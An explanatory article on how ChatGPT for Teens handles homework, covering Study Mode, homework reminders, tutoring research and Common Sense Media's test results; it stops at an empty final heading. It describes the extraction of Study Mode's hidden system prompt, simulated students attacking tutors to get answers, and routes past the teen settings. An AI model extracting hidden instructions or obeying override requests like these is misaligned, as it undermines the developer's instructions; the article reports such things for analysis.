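# Homework help that withholds direct answers in ChatGPT for Teens

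## What ChatGPT for Teens does with schoolwork

ChatGPT for Teens is how OpenAI offers its chatbot, ChatGPT, to users aged 13 to 17. It launched on 18 August 2026. Teenagers use it in the existing app, and the model is not cut down. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, calls it "the same capable ChatGPT". It adds reminders and study tools, and a parent who links accounts with the teen can manage some of the settings.

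Given an essay title, an ordinary chatbot will write an essay that a student can hand in. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the teen version can instead guide a student who wants a quick answer "toward the steps and questions that help them work through it themselves". OpenAI intends this for study outside the classroom and has a separate product for schools, ChatGPT for Teachers. The teen version also has stricter limits on content about self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sex, and on romantic talk or any hint that the chatbot has feelings.

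ChatGPT for Teens steers schoolwork less firmly than people might assume. OpenAI mostly describes suggestions, and the settings that would start every new chat in a tutoring mode are off until a parent or the teen turns them on.

ChatGPT for Teens rolled out worldwide on Free and paid personal plans, with availability widening over the following weeks (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*). OpenAI expected to finish the rollout within about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*.

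### Who gets it

OpenAI moves accounts into ChatGPT for Teens rather than having users sign up for it. It moves an account when the user has given an age between 13 and 17, when an age check shows the user is under 18, or when a prediction model estimates from the account's behavior that the user is under 18.

OpenAI predicts users' ages because anyone can type a false date of birth. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals that include the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that the user talks about. The estimate can override the stated birth date. It can also change, so a user who has had the adult version for months may later receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. An adult whom the model has mistaken for a teenager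 can regain the adult version by taking a selfie for Persona, an identity-checking company, after which OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

OpenAI was predicting users' ages well before it launched ChatGPT for Teens. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) dates the rollout to 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later.

Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI estimates users' ages and does not routinely verify them. A fifteen-year-old who wants the adult version can therefore keep it, and see none of the teen study features described below, if they claimed to be twenty at sign-up and the model classifies their habits as adult. The number of such accounts is unknown, and The Next Web noted that at launch OpenAI had not said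 how accurately the system performed in testing.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the system has correctly placed a fifteen-year-old in ChatGPT for Teens, and the teen photographs an algebra worksheet due in the morning and asks for the answers.

Before some image uploads, ChatGPT for Teens reminds the user to check the picture for sensitive information. OpenAI illustrates this with a photo of handwritten maths notes. If the system classifies a request as an attempt to get around the assignment, it shows what OpenAI calls the Responsible Homework Reminder.

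The system has to guess the student's intent, because the same photo could come from a student who has finished the worksheet and wants to check it. In the launch post, OpenAI describes the trigger only as a teen who "appears to be trying to shortcut an assignment" and lists no cues. That is too little to tell how often the reminder appears after an honest question or fails to appear after a plain request for the answers.

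The reminder points the teen to Study Mode, ChatGPT's tutoring setting. In OpenAI's own example, ChatGPT asks how the teen wants to approach an algebra problem, and Study Mode then works through it one step at a time. For the worksheet, Study Mode would ask what the teen already knows about factoring, where they got stuck and what they would try next, instead of listing the solutions. It gives feedback on the teen's answers, may add a hint, and at some point asks a further question to check whether the teen has understood. If all goes well, the teen still finishes the worksheet, but it takes somewhat longer and they do the work themselves.

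A teen can still get direct answers. The reminders "can be ignored", according to Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*, and a teen who has accepted Study Mode can leave it. Study Mode also sometimes gives the solution unprompted. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* warns that "there may be times when it gives a direct answer" and advises users to ask for hints or a quiz instead. That advice helps a student who wanted to be taught and got the answer by accident, but it does little to stop one who wanted the answer.

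### The features and their switches

A teen account starts with the following settings, according to the help pages already named and the list of parental settings in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

| Feature | What it does | At the start | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study Mode | Replies with questions, hints, steps and knowledge checks | Off | The teen, in any regular chat |
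| Study Mode for all new chats | Opens every new regular chat in Study Mode | Off | A linked parent |
| Study Hours | Opens new regular chats in Study Mode at chosen times | Off, no hours set | The teen or a linked parent |
| Homework reminder | Suggests Study Mode when a teen seems to want an assignment done | On | No switch listed |
| Quizzes | Practice questions with feedback | Available in some accounts | No switch listed; the teen decides whether to use them |
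| Learning visualizations | Interactive displays for topics in maths and science | Available | No switch listed; the teen decides whether to use them |

Parents are most likely to be surprised that Study Mode is off by default. An under-18 account that nobody has configured opens in regular ChatGPT, and someone has to select Study Mode from a menu. The teen still gets starter prompts that lean towards studying and may see the homework reminder.

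Users turn on Study Mode by picking Study from the tools menu in a regular chat, on the web or on a phone. It works on any plan and with any model. It can use uploaded notes, a syllabus or a photo of a problem. If the user has ChatGPT's memory turned on, it may also draw on earlier chats, for instance on which topics the student has covered before. On the desktop site, users turn it off by putting the cursor next to the Study marker in the message box and pressing Backspace.

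Study Mode is not available in Temporary Chats, in GPTs (versions of the chatbot that users customise for particular purposes) or in Projects, which group related chats and files. The parental setting and Study Hours also do not apply in GPTs or Projects.

Study Hours lets a family schedule times, such as four to seven on school days, when each new regular chat opens with Study Mode already on. The teen can still use ChatGPT during those hours. A separate setting, Quiet Hours, blocks access altogether during scheduled times.

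OpenAI's help pages conflict on two points about these settings. On the Study Mode page, OpenAI writes that Study Hours "replace the older Study mode setting", the parental control that opens all new chats in Study Mode. But OpenAI's parental controls page still lists both as separate settings, as does Engadget's guide, which was published after the launch. The older setting therefore probably still exists, and the sentence about replacing it is either premature or wrong. The second conflict is over who may set Study Hours. OpenAI describes the schedule as a tool for parents on the Study Mode page, but says in the launch post and on the main help page that teens can set it too. The latter two sources seem more reliable because they are specifically about the teen version.

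Both settings control only how new chats start, so chats that are already open don't change. OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly, but this implies that a teen whose Study Hours begin at 4:00 p.m. could open a regular chat at 3:55 and keep using it all evening.

OpenAI does not say directly whether a teen can delete the Study marker from a chat that Study Hours opened. Probably the parent controls the schedule and the teen can still leave Study Mode in a given conversation. OpenAI says only that the parental setting "controls how eligible new conversations start", and its instructions for turning Study Mode off make no exception for teen accounts. The one situation they describe in which the Study selector disappears is in ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, where an administrator can require Study Mode for regular conversations. However, OpenAI also tells users whose settings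 someone else manages to ask a parent or administrator for changes, which could mean that the parent's choice applies inside the chat too.

### What a linked parent can and cannot do

The parental settings work only when the parent's and teen's accounts are linked. Either person can send an invitation, and the other has to accept it. A parent can link with several teens, but a teen can link with only one parent or guardian at a time. While the accounts are linked, the teen can see which settings are on but cannot change the ones the parent manages. The parent cannot read the teen's conversations or see activity as it happens, so a parent who turns on Study Hours cannot see whether the teen then studied.

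Either the parent or the teen can end the link at any time without the other's consent. If the teen ends it, the parent is notified and loses control of the settings. When OpenAI identifies the user as having turned 18, the link ends automatically and the account leaves the teen version.

OpenAI's safety features do not depend on parents the way its schoolwork features do. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, told Ortutay that the idea was to make the teen chatbot safe "even if you don't use parental controls". Engadget observed that many of the schoolwork features that matter most for teaching require a parent to link accounts and turn them on. That is slightly too strong, since teens can choose Study Mode and set Study Hours themselves, but it is true in practice for students who would rather not use them. Without a linked parent, the homework reminder is the only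 study feature these students see unprompted when they ask for an answer.

### From an option in 2025 to the teen version

Most of the schoolwork features in ChatGPT for Teens are older than the product. OpenAI released Study Mode on 29 July 2025 for signed-in users on its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans. *Introducing study mode* (2025) says OpenAI built it "with college students in mind". Study Mode ran on written instructions to the model, which OpenAI admitted would produce some inconsistent behaviour. Users could switch it on and off during a conversation, which OpenAI advertised as flexibility.

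Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reported that a student who asked outright for the answer in Study Mode would be reminded that working it out was the better way to learn. But answers were "still readily available", the article said, because anyone could turn the mode off. OpenAI had no parental control at that point for keeping a student in Study Mode, as BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* pointed out, so the mode depended on students choosing to use it.

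The learning visualizations came out in March 2026, covering more than 70 topics. By the August launch, OpenAI put the number at over 300, including integrals, mitosis and the phases of the moon, The Next Web reported. OpenAI wrote in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, a post of 16 July 2026, that 18 million people a week were using the interactive maths and science material. That figure covers ChatGPT users of every age, so it doesn't show how many teenagers use the visualizations for schoolwork.

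In an update dated 13 July 2026, OpenAI announced that parents with linked accounts could turn on Study Mode for their teen, which would then be on at the start of every new chat. A year earlier, only the student could decide whether to use it.

The August launch added the homework reminders and Study Hours, and grouped the existing tools under one name. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, dated 7 October 2026, announced new flashcards and quizzes, and College Planner, a tool for managing college applications.

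### What OpenAI suggests, presets and enforces

OpenAI describes the homework features in mild terms. According to the main help page, homework reminders "may suggest study mode", and Study Mode and related tools "can offer hints, step-by-step guidance, follow-up questions, and knowledge checks". The launch post uses slightly stronger wording, with reminders that "redirect" a teen. In each case the teen sees a message with a suggestion and decides what to do about it.

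Study Hours and the parent's Study Mode setting are defaults that determine how a chat starts unless someone acts to change it. They may have a considerable effect on a student who never thinks about settings, but less on one who wants to get around them. That student can use an old chat, a Project or a GPT instead.

ChatGPT for Teens enforces some rules, but very few of them affect homework. Teens cannot choose to leave the teen version, because the documented way out is a check that the user is 18 or older. While their account is linked to a parent's, they cannot use ChatGPT during Quiet Hours or switch off a default the parent has set. They can end the link, but the parent will find out. Outside Quiet Hours, none of these rules stops ChatGPT from writing an essay in an ordinary chat. Study Mode is not compulsory in ChatGPT for Teens. ChatGPT Edu administrators can require it, but the requirement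 does not apply to GPTs or Projects.

Some press coverage said that ChatGPT for Teens refuses to do homework. Keverenge (2026) appeared on launch day under the headline *OpenAI's new ChatGPT for Teens refuses to do kids' homework*, although the article itself describes a reminder that "can redirect students toward working through problems". TechRadar's headline *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers' homework is exactly how AI should behave* praised the company for the refusal. OpenAI's launch post and its help pages on the teen version, Study Mode and parental controls do not use the word "refuse". To refuse, the chatbot would have to keep withholding the answer after a student dismissed the reminder and asked again, and OpenAI has not promised that.

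## How a chatbot is made to tutor instead of answer

Continuing to withhold an answer goes against much of a chatbot's training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using people's ratings of its replies. People usually rate a reply higher when it does what they asked. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, points out that such ratings reward replies that are helpful right away. They don't teach the model when a tutor should ask a question, explain or give the answer.

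*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) covers students who used a language model for course assignments, including exercises on data analysis and search algorithms. More than half of the model's replies were complete solutions, and 40.3% were detailed explanations. Fewer than 5% gave a hint, prompted the student to think or kept help to a minimum. Students who asked for a piece of writing got the most complete help.

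Developers can make a chatbot tutor instead of answer by adding written instructions to the conversation, by putting other software around the model, or by training the model to teach. The goal in each case is what teachers call scaffolding, which is support fitted to what a learner can already do and removed as the learner improves.

### One equation, three kinds of help

For the equation 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, the direct answer is x = 11, which a student can copy without reading the question.

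A worked solution multiplies out the bracket to get 3x − 6 = 2x + 5, subtracts 2x from both sides to get x − 6 = 5, and adds 6 to get x = 11. It might end by checking that both sides equal 27 when x is 11. The student can see why each line follows from the one before, but hasn't done any of the steps and can still hand in the whole thing.

Guided help starts from something the student has tried. Suppose the tutor asks for an attempt at 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 and the student answers x = 7. The tutor can easily tell that this is wrong, because it makes the left side 15 and the right side 19. Finding the mistake is harder. A student who multiplies only the x by 3 gets 3x − 2 = 2x + 5, which gives x = 7. A student who expands the bracket correctly but then subtracts 6 instead of adding it gets x = −1. An answer of 7 therefore suggests a mistake in expanding the bracket, but the tutor can't be sure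 without seeing the working, so a sensible first reply is to ask what the student wrote after removing the bracket.

A student shows the tutor a line of work that expands 3(x − 2) to 3x − 2. The line shows where the mistake is, but not whether the student was careless or believes that the 3 applies only to the x. Asking "What does the 3 multiply?" helps to tell which. A careless student will probably correct the line to 3x − 6, while a student with the wrong rule will say "the x". The second student needs more than another question, so the tutor could show that 3(5 − 2) is 9 but 3 × 5 − 2 is 13.

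Once the student has 3x − 6 = 2x + 5, the tutor has to judge whether they can finish alone, and let them if so. Reaching x = 11 doesn't show whether the misunderstanding is gone, so the tutor could then set 4(x − 3) = 3x + 1, where the correct answer is 13 and the old mistake gives 4.

Chatbots are much better at recognising a student's mistake than at giving the student a concrete next step. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026), an automated evaluator scored replies by four commercial chatbots to students in recorded tutoring conversations. ChatGPT 5.5 Instant scored 98% on recognising that the student had made a mistake, 75.5% on locating it, and 59.5% on giving the student something concrete to do next. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models showed the same pattern, scoring between 46.5% and 63.5% on giving a next step. Most of the four were their makers' faster,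 cheaper models, so stronger ones may do better.

### Study Mode's written instructions

OpenAI built Study Mode in 2025 with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds to the conversation and users don't normally see. The underlying model stays the same and receives these instructions along with the student's messages.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, got Study Mode to print its instructions on launch day. Several ways of asking produced the same text, which is good evidence that the model was copying real instructions rather than inventing them. The instructions tell the model to find out the user's goals and school level, and to explain things at a tenth-grade level (age 15 or 16) if the user doesn't give one. It should build on what the user knows, guide them with questions, hints and small steps, and check after the hard parts that they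 can restate or use the idea. It should also be brief and vary its activities, for example by asking the user to teach the material back. The most emphatic line, in capitals, is "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM," and the next sentence tells the model to help the user find the answers to homework questions instead of giving them.

These instructions alone can make ChatGPT refuse a request it would otherwise fulfill. For its *Parents' Ultimate Guide to ChatGPT Study Mode*, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, asked regular ChatGPT and Study Mode the same question about *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The tester then asked each for a short paragraph with a few typos, so that it would sound like a ninth-grader. Regular ChatGPT wrote one, typos included. Study Mode declined and asked the tester to write a sentence or two first. A single conversation can't show how often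 this happens.

OpenAI accepted some inconsistency from these instructions because rewriting a prompt is much faster than retraining a model. It said the approach "lets us quickly learn from real student feedback". The company planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked best.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has trained Study Mode's tutoring behaviour into its models, though it may have trained in some of it without saying so. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (March 2026) still described Study Mode as running on custom system instructions, and the August post launching ChatGPT for Teens didn't announce any change. The wording of the prompt has probably changed, since the company has tested two variants of Study Mode on college students.

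Habits from training can keep a model from fully following its prompt. In *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, Furze describes asking for help with the word "synecdoche" and getting a string of questions followed by a quiz, with no pause for a reply. The instructions ask for a good back-and-forth, so the model followed only some of them.

*TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) describes the same problem on a larger scale. In early 2024 Polygence, a tutoring company that Perczel and Chow co-founded, tried to turn GPT-4 into a mentor for student research projects. It wrote one prompt for each stage of a project, but the prompts grew to between 500 and 1,000 words, and GPT-4 could not follow everything in them. Breaking the stages into smaller ones, with prompts of 200 to 300 words, helped somewhat. The company then added human tutors to check students' progress, which also helped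 but didn't solve the underlying problems. Newer models follow long instructions better than GPT-4 did. But Perczel and colleagues also argue that no prompt can list everything a good tutor would do in every situation, and that deeper objection still applies. They have a commercial reason to make this argument, because they are developing models trained on Polygence's tutoring data.

### Spotting the request and checking the reply

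Developers can also put a classifier in front of the model. This is usually a small, cheap model that sorts each message into a category, such as a question about a concept or a demand for the solution. The homework reminder must depend on something similar, though OpenAI has not published the details. The company has described classifiers that pick out "learning moments" in chats after removing identifying details, but it uses them to study how people learn and doesn't connect them with the reminder.

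*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes in unusual detail a tutoring system built for two undergraduate programming courses. A classifier labels the student's message, but a separate program sets the limit on help using the student's record. That program never reads what the student wrote, so a student can't raise the limit by persuasion. After the model drafts a reply, another program removes any solution code, and a second model checks the riskier drafts against the limit.

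The limits are arranged in eight levels, each allowing more help than the last. For the equation above, the lowest levels would encourage the student and restate the problem. The middle levels would point to the rule for brackets, ask about the next step or describe the method in words. The higher levels would give a worked example of a different problem and an outline with gaps. The top level is the full solution, which only the instructor can unlock.

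Pisan tested the system on scripted students, with about two dozen messages in each run. At first, about 77% of replies stayed within the limit when the scripted student pressed for more, and the checking model sent back 43% of the replies to honest requests for help. One reason for these rejections was that the classifier treated "here is my code, what is wrong?" as a plain question, so the student did not get the extra help that the system allows those who show an attempt. After several rounds of corrections, all replies stayed within the limit under pressure, and no replies to honest requests were sent back. These results are good, but the test was very small, and Pisan has not yet measured how the tutor affects learning.

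The last failures were subtle. The tutor wrote no code but named the exact bug, which left the student nothing to find. In the algebra problem, the equivalent would be telling the student they forgot to multiply the 2 by 3, which does the hardest part for them without revealing the 11.

Researchers call it answer leakage when a tutoring system gives away a solution it is supposed to guide the student towards. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, cite a 2023 study in which a ChatGPT-based tutor leaked answers in 66% of interactions. In their own tests, several newer tutors also leaked at high rates when simulated students tried to get the answer. Kadir's wider definition also covers giving away the decisive calculation or narrowing the problem so far that the student no longer has to work out the key step.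 Under this definition, the same reply can be a leak or good teaching, depending on how much help the tutor is allowed to give at that moment.

Kadir also tested a strict filter on 599 replies drafted by Google's Gemini 3.5. A panel of three Gemini models judged by majority that 181 of the drafts leaked. The filter replaced any draft that broke the rules with a stock reply. This reduced the number of leaks to zero, but the filter replaced 581 of the 599 drafts, and the panel rated the results as less helpful. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given only a tutoring prompt. It leaked in 19 of 599 replies and kept high scores for helpfulness. The two runs differed in both model and prompt, so they don't show that prompting is better than filtering, but they do suggest that a filter this strict is a poor substitute for a model that already tutors well.

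Checking one reply at a time also misses leaks that build up across replies. A student can ask for a worked solution to the same problem with different numbers, perhaps in a new chat, and then copy the method. Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, tested a permanent record of the steps a tutor has already given away to each learner. In a simulation of 3,000 problems, the record cut leakage through renumbered problems from 100% to 10.6%, while honest learners still completed 94% to 99.5% of their problems. In a test on 60 problems with two small language models as tutors, leakage fell from 58% to 8% for one model and from 100% to 18% for the other. OpenAI's launch posts don't describe such a record for Study Mode. It would be awkward to apply, because a worked example with different numbers is often what a stuck student needs.

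### Training the model to teach

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used reinforcement learning to change the model itself. A model trained this way attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Here the attempts were tutoring conversations about maths problems, up to 16 turns long, with a second language model playing the student. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 problems and tested it on 500 others.

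After each conversation, the simulated student tried the problem several times, and the share of correct answers became the tutor's score. Other models then judged the conversation, and if any of them found that the tutor had leaked the solution or been unhelpful, a fixed penalty, λ, was subtracted from the score. Suppose the student succeeds 100% of the time when the tutor tells it the answer and 60% of the time when the tutor only gives hints. Without a penalty, the model learns to tell the answer, because that scores 1 and hinting scores 0.6. Setting λ to 0.5 lowers the score for telling to 0.5, so the model learns to hint instead.

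The results below show how often each tutor leaked the solution and how much higher the simulated student's success rate was after the conversation than before.

| Tutor | Conversations with a leaked solution | Rise in student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before this training | 29.3% | 11.3 points |
| Trained, no penalty | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 points |
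| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 points |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 points |
| GPT-4o with a tutoring prompt | 35.2% | 33.1 points |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's tutoring model | 0.9% | 4.3 points |

Raising the penalty from zero to 0.5 cut leakage by 64 percentage points and lowered student success by only about 5 points. Raising it further to 1.5 cut leakage by another 20 points but lowered success by almost 10 more. LearnLM hardly ever leaked, but its students were hardly better off after the conversation, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that it holds back too much when a student needs direct guidance. But less leakage doesn't always mean less help, since the model trained with a penalty of 1.5 leaked far less than it had before training and also helped the student more.

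These figures probably exaggerate how much students lose when a tutor withholds answers. The simulated student answers with the conversation still in front of it, so a leaked solution raises its score even if it has learned nothing. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring learning would take a later test that makes students apply what they learned. Their study also used no human students, and a language model playing a fifteen-year-old doesn't get bored or give up the way a real one does.

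A real student who thinks the 3 multiplies only the x might be asked "What does the 3 multiply?", answer incorrectly, and then be asked the same question in different words. The tutor hasn't given away the answer, but it hasn't taught the student anything either. A better tutor would give more help after one or two wrong answers, by explaining the rule or working through a similar equation. Pisan also counts excessive withholding as a failure, because frustrated students will go back to an ordinary chatbot. In ChatGPT, they can do that by turning Study Mode off.

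Some tests of tutoring quality take little account of what the tutor has already tried. The five-point scale in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) gives its top mark to a reply that fully withholds the answer and asks a short question about the student's exact error. A long, polished explanation that states the answer gets a 1 or a 2. "What does the 3 multiply?" would get a 5 the first time and perhaps the third time too, although by then it would be a bad reply. *MathTutorBench* (2025), a test of maths tutoring, similarly ranks questions that get at the root of an error above hints about the next step, and puts a bare "your answer is incorrect" near the bottom.

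Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested their models on MathTutorBench and found that training improved the style of the replies much more than the diagnosis. For the model trained with λ at 1.25, the share of replies that beat a human teacher's on scaffolding rose from 37% to 57%. Its score for locating the student's mistake fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35, and its score for correcting mistakes stayed close to zero. So a model can learn to ask questions as a tutor would without getting better at working out what the student has misunderstood.

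### What OpenAI's Model Spec says about schoolwork

The Model Spec is OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave. In December 2025 the company added principles for users under 18. Its summary of them, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), lists four commitments: to put teens' safety first, encourage support from people offline, treat teens as teens, and be open about what they can expect. The risks it names are largely the ones behind the teen version's content limits. Neither this summary nor OpenAI's August 2026 description of an updated version mentions schoolwork. Judging by these accounts, the teen principles give the model no particular reason to withhold a homework answer.

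OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a "chain of command" that determines which instructions take priority when they conflict. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) illustrates this with a maths tutor. A developer has told the model to give a ninth-grader hints, one step at a time, and not the solution. If the student tells the model to ignore that and solve the problem, the model should still follow the developer's instruction.

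Study Mode appears to work the same way, except that OpenAI writes the instruction. Turning Study Mode off removes the instruction, so a student's request for the answer no longer conflicts with it.

### Google, Anthropic and Khan Academy

Google has gone furthest in training models to teach. It developed LearnLM using both synthetic and human-collected data, and Kadir notes that Google has built LearnLM's abilities into its main Gemini models since the 2.5 series. Gemini's tutoring setting, Guided Learning, draws on that work and on written instructions. Perczel and colleagues describe Learning Mode, the tutoring setting in Anthropic's chatbot Claude, as the product of prompting, like Study Mode. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT*, Learning Mode also asks follow-up questions and encourages students to reflect. Khan Academy, a non-profit that publishes free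 lessons, launched its tutor Khanmigo in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4 and instructed it to guide students instead of giving them answers.

In 2025, Perczel and colleagues informally compared the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic settings by hand, on subjects ranging from quadratic equations to Latin and black holes. All three companies have released newer models since. None of the settings did much to find out what the student already knew or wanted to learn, and all tended to offer a few multiple-choice options where an open question would have been better. ChatGPT still gave away answers with little prompting. When a student was confused, Gemini and Claude kept rephrasing the problem and did little to find out what the student didn't understand.

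## Tests of whether ChatGPT for Teens withholds answers

Perczel and colleagues compared the tutoring settings before ChatGPT for Teens existed. Common Sense Media has since tested the teen version at length. Its Youth AI Safety Institute had spent five weeks testing ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers when OpenAI launched the new version in August 2026, so it could repeat the tests and compare the results.

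Torney and Radesky published a list of questions in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* on launch day, before the institute had tried the new version. Torney directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, and Radesky is a paediatrician who advises the institute. They asked how easily a teen could get past the homework reminder without leaving the chat, and whether a stuck or frustrated teen could get the answer by switching modes or logging out. They had also noticed that one of OpenAI's pictures of the study tools showed the teen having to choose between getting an answer and learning step by step.

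### The homework test

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) draws on more than 4,000 prompts, and one of its eight findings concerns schoolwork. Testers sent about half of the prompts between 13 July and 17 August, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September.

For the homework test, the testers used two accounts, one registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent's account, the other registered to a 17-year-old with no linked parent. They gave each account 40 assignments, all based on two tasks: a set of eighth-grade problems on the Pythagorean theorem and a high school history writing task. They attached the assignment file and asked ChatGPT to complete it.

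After the launch, the testers did the same on new accounts of the same ages. OpenAI was moving accounts to the teen version gradually, so the testers first confirmed that it had moved the new accounts.

| When | Study Mode | Account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Off | Both | ChatGPT completed about 80% of assignments |
| After launch | Off | Both | The homework reminder appeared in 91% of runs, and ChatGPT completed 80 of 80 assignments |
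| After launch | On, through Study Hours | Age 13, linked | A choice including "Show me the answer" appeared in 43% of responses |
| After launch | On, chosen by the user | Age 17, not linked | The same choice appeared in 90% of responses |
| After launch | On through Study Hours, then left by the user | Linked | ChatGPT completed every assignment |

### With Study Mode off

Since Study Mode is off by default, these results apply to any teenager who simply opens the app and asks.

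The reminder appeared in 91% of these runs, so OpenAI's system is good at recognising a plain request to do an assignment, at least when the assignment is attached. But ChatGPT still did the work every time. Launch-day headlines about a chatbot that refuses to do homework were wrong about both of these tasks.

The testers followed a script and ignored the reminder every time, so the test can't measure how many real students would follow it into Study Mode. The 91% figure also doesn't measure how often the reminder appears when it shouldn't, because the testers always asked for the finished work. Measuring that would require a second set of requests, from students who want an explanation or want a completed worksheet checked.

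### With Study Mode on

When a tester asked for a finished assignment with Study Mode on, ChatGPT often replied with a pop-up that asked how the teen wanted to proceed and included the option "Show me the answer." When a tester selected that option, ChatGPT usually gave the answer, but it occasionally still declined to produce a complete assignment.

The easiest way to get a direct answer was to use a button that OpenAI had provided. When testers didn't use it, Study Mode typically walked them through the work, a better result than research on answer leakage might have suggested. The written instructions behind Study Mode seem to hold up reasonably well against a simple request for the answer.

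It isn't clear why the pop-up appeared about twice as often on one account as on the other. The accounts differed in the user's age, whether a parent had linked to them, and how Study Mode was turned on. Age is probably not the reason, since the institute found no difference between 13- and 17-year-olds' accounts in any of its tests. Study Hours might make the pop-up less frequent, but that is a guess based on one account of each kind.

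Even the lower figure, 43%, leaves a student plenty of chances to take the answer. Fowler (2026), writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, stresses that this figure comes from hours when a parent had asked for Study Mode. It is also a share of responses, and a tutoring conversation has several. If each response had a separate 43% chance of mentioning the choice to take the answer, a student would see that choice at least once in three responses about 81% of the time.

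A teen can also leave Study Mode during hours that a parent has set. OpenAI's help pages were unclear about this, but testers were able to leave, and regular ChatGPT then completed all of their assignments.

### How much 80 out of 80 proves

ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments without a refusal. If it refuses a fixed share of requests, r, and each run is independent, the chance of seeing no refusals in 80 runs is (1 − r)⁸⁰. If r were 10%, that chance would be about 1 in 4,600, so a refusal rate that high is very unlikely. At 3.7%, the chance reaches 5%, the usual cut-off, so on these assumptions the true refusal rate is below about 4%.

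The runs were not independent, because they repeated two tasks. If ChatGPT solves a set of triangle problems one day, it will probably solve the same set the next day. The testers also left ChatGPT's memory on, which is the default, so earlier runs on an account may have influenced later ones.

The 4% limit therefore applies, at best, to these two assignments and is much weaker evidence about homework in general. If ChatGPT always refused half of all kinds of assignment and always completed the other half, testers who picked two kinds at random would have a one in four chance of picking two that it completes. They would then record 80 completions out of 80. Nobody has reason to think that ChatGPT for Teens behaves like this, but testing 40 different assignments twice each would have been much more informative than testing two assignments 40 times each. The test could have included lab reports,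 translations, reading questions and programming exercises.

The rise in the completion rate from about 80% before the launch to 100% after it is too big to be luck if the runs were anything like independent. If the rate were still 80%, the chance of 80 completions in a row would be about 1 in 56 million. The test can't identify what changed between July and September. The institute lists as a limitation that OpenAI may have altered the underlying model in those weeks, since the effect of that would be impossible to separate from the effect of the new teen settings.

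Giving adult accounts the same assignments in the same weeks would have helped show whether the model or the new settings caused the rise. The model would have been the likelier cause if adult accounts showed a similar rise, and the settings if only teen accounts did. Without that comparison, it would be unfair to conclude that ChatGPT for Teens made the chatbot more likely to do homework. The evidence does support the weaker claim, still awkward for OpenAI, that the launch did not make ChatGPT any less likely to do these two assignments when asked.

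The institute also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed with one another. This matters little for the triangle problems, where a reply either contains the solutions or doesn't. It matters more for the history task, because if a reply gives a sample essay with advice to rewrite it, one rater might call that a completed assignment and another might call it guided help. The pre-launch figure is more open to such disagreement, because raters judged about a fifth of those replies to fall short of a finished assignment.

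### The "Unacceptable" rating

The assessment gives ChatGPT an overall rating of "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, mainly because of how it handles teenagers in crisis rather than how it helps with homework. The institute expects a chatbot to point a teenager to help in at least 95% of the cases where the institute's psychiatrists think help is needed. ChatGPT fell short of that for suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania.

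The institute bases its ratings on how serious each harm would be and how likely it is, rather than averaging its scores. It considers taking shortcuts in schoolwork moderately serious and highly likely, because it occurred in most or all of the runs. ChatGPT was rated "High risk" for effectiveness, the category that includes Study Mode. This is milder than the "Unacceptable" rating it received for keeping parents involved. Study Hours contributed to that rating, but was a small part of a complaint mostly about crisis alerts.

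In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Torney argued that parents will hear that the new version won't simply do their child's homework, but that in testing it did not behave very differently from the old one. The figures for finished assignments support this. His summary is less accurate about the reminder, which is new and nearly always appeared, and about Study Mode, which mostly tutored when testers let it.

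### OpenAI's reply

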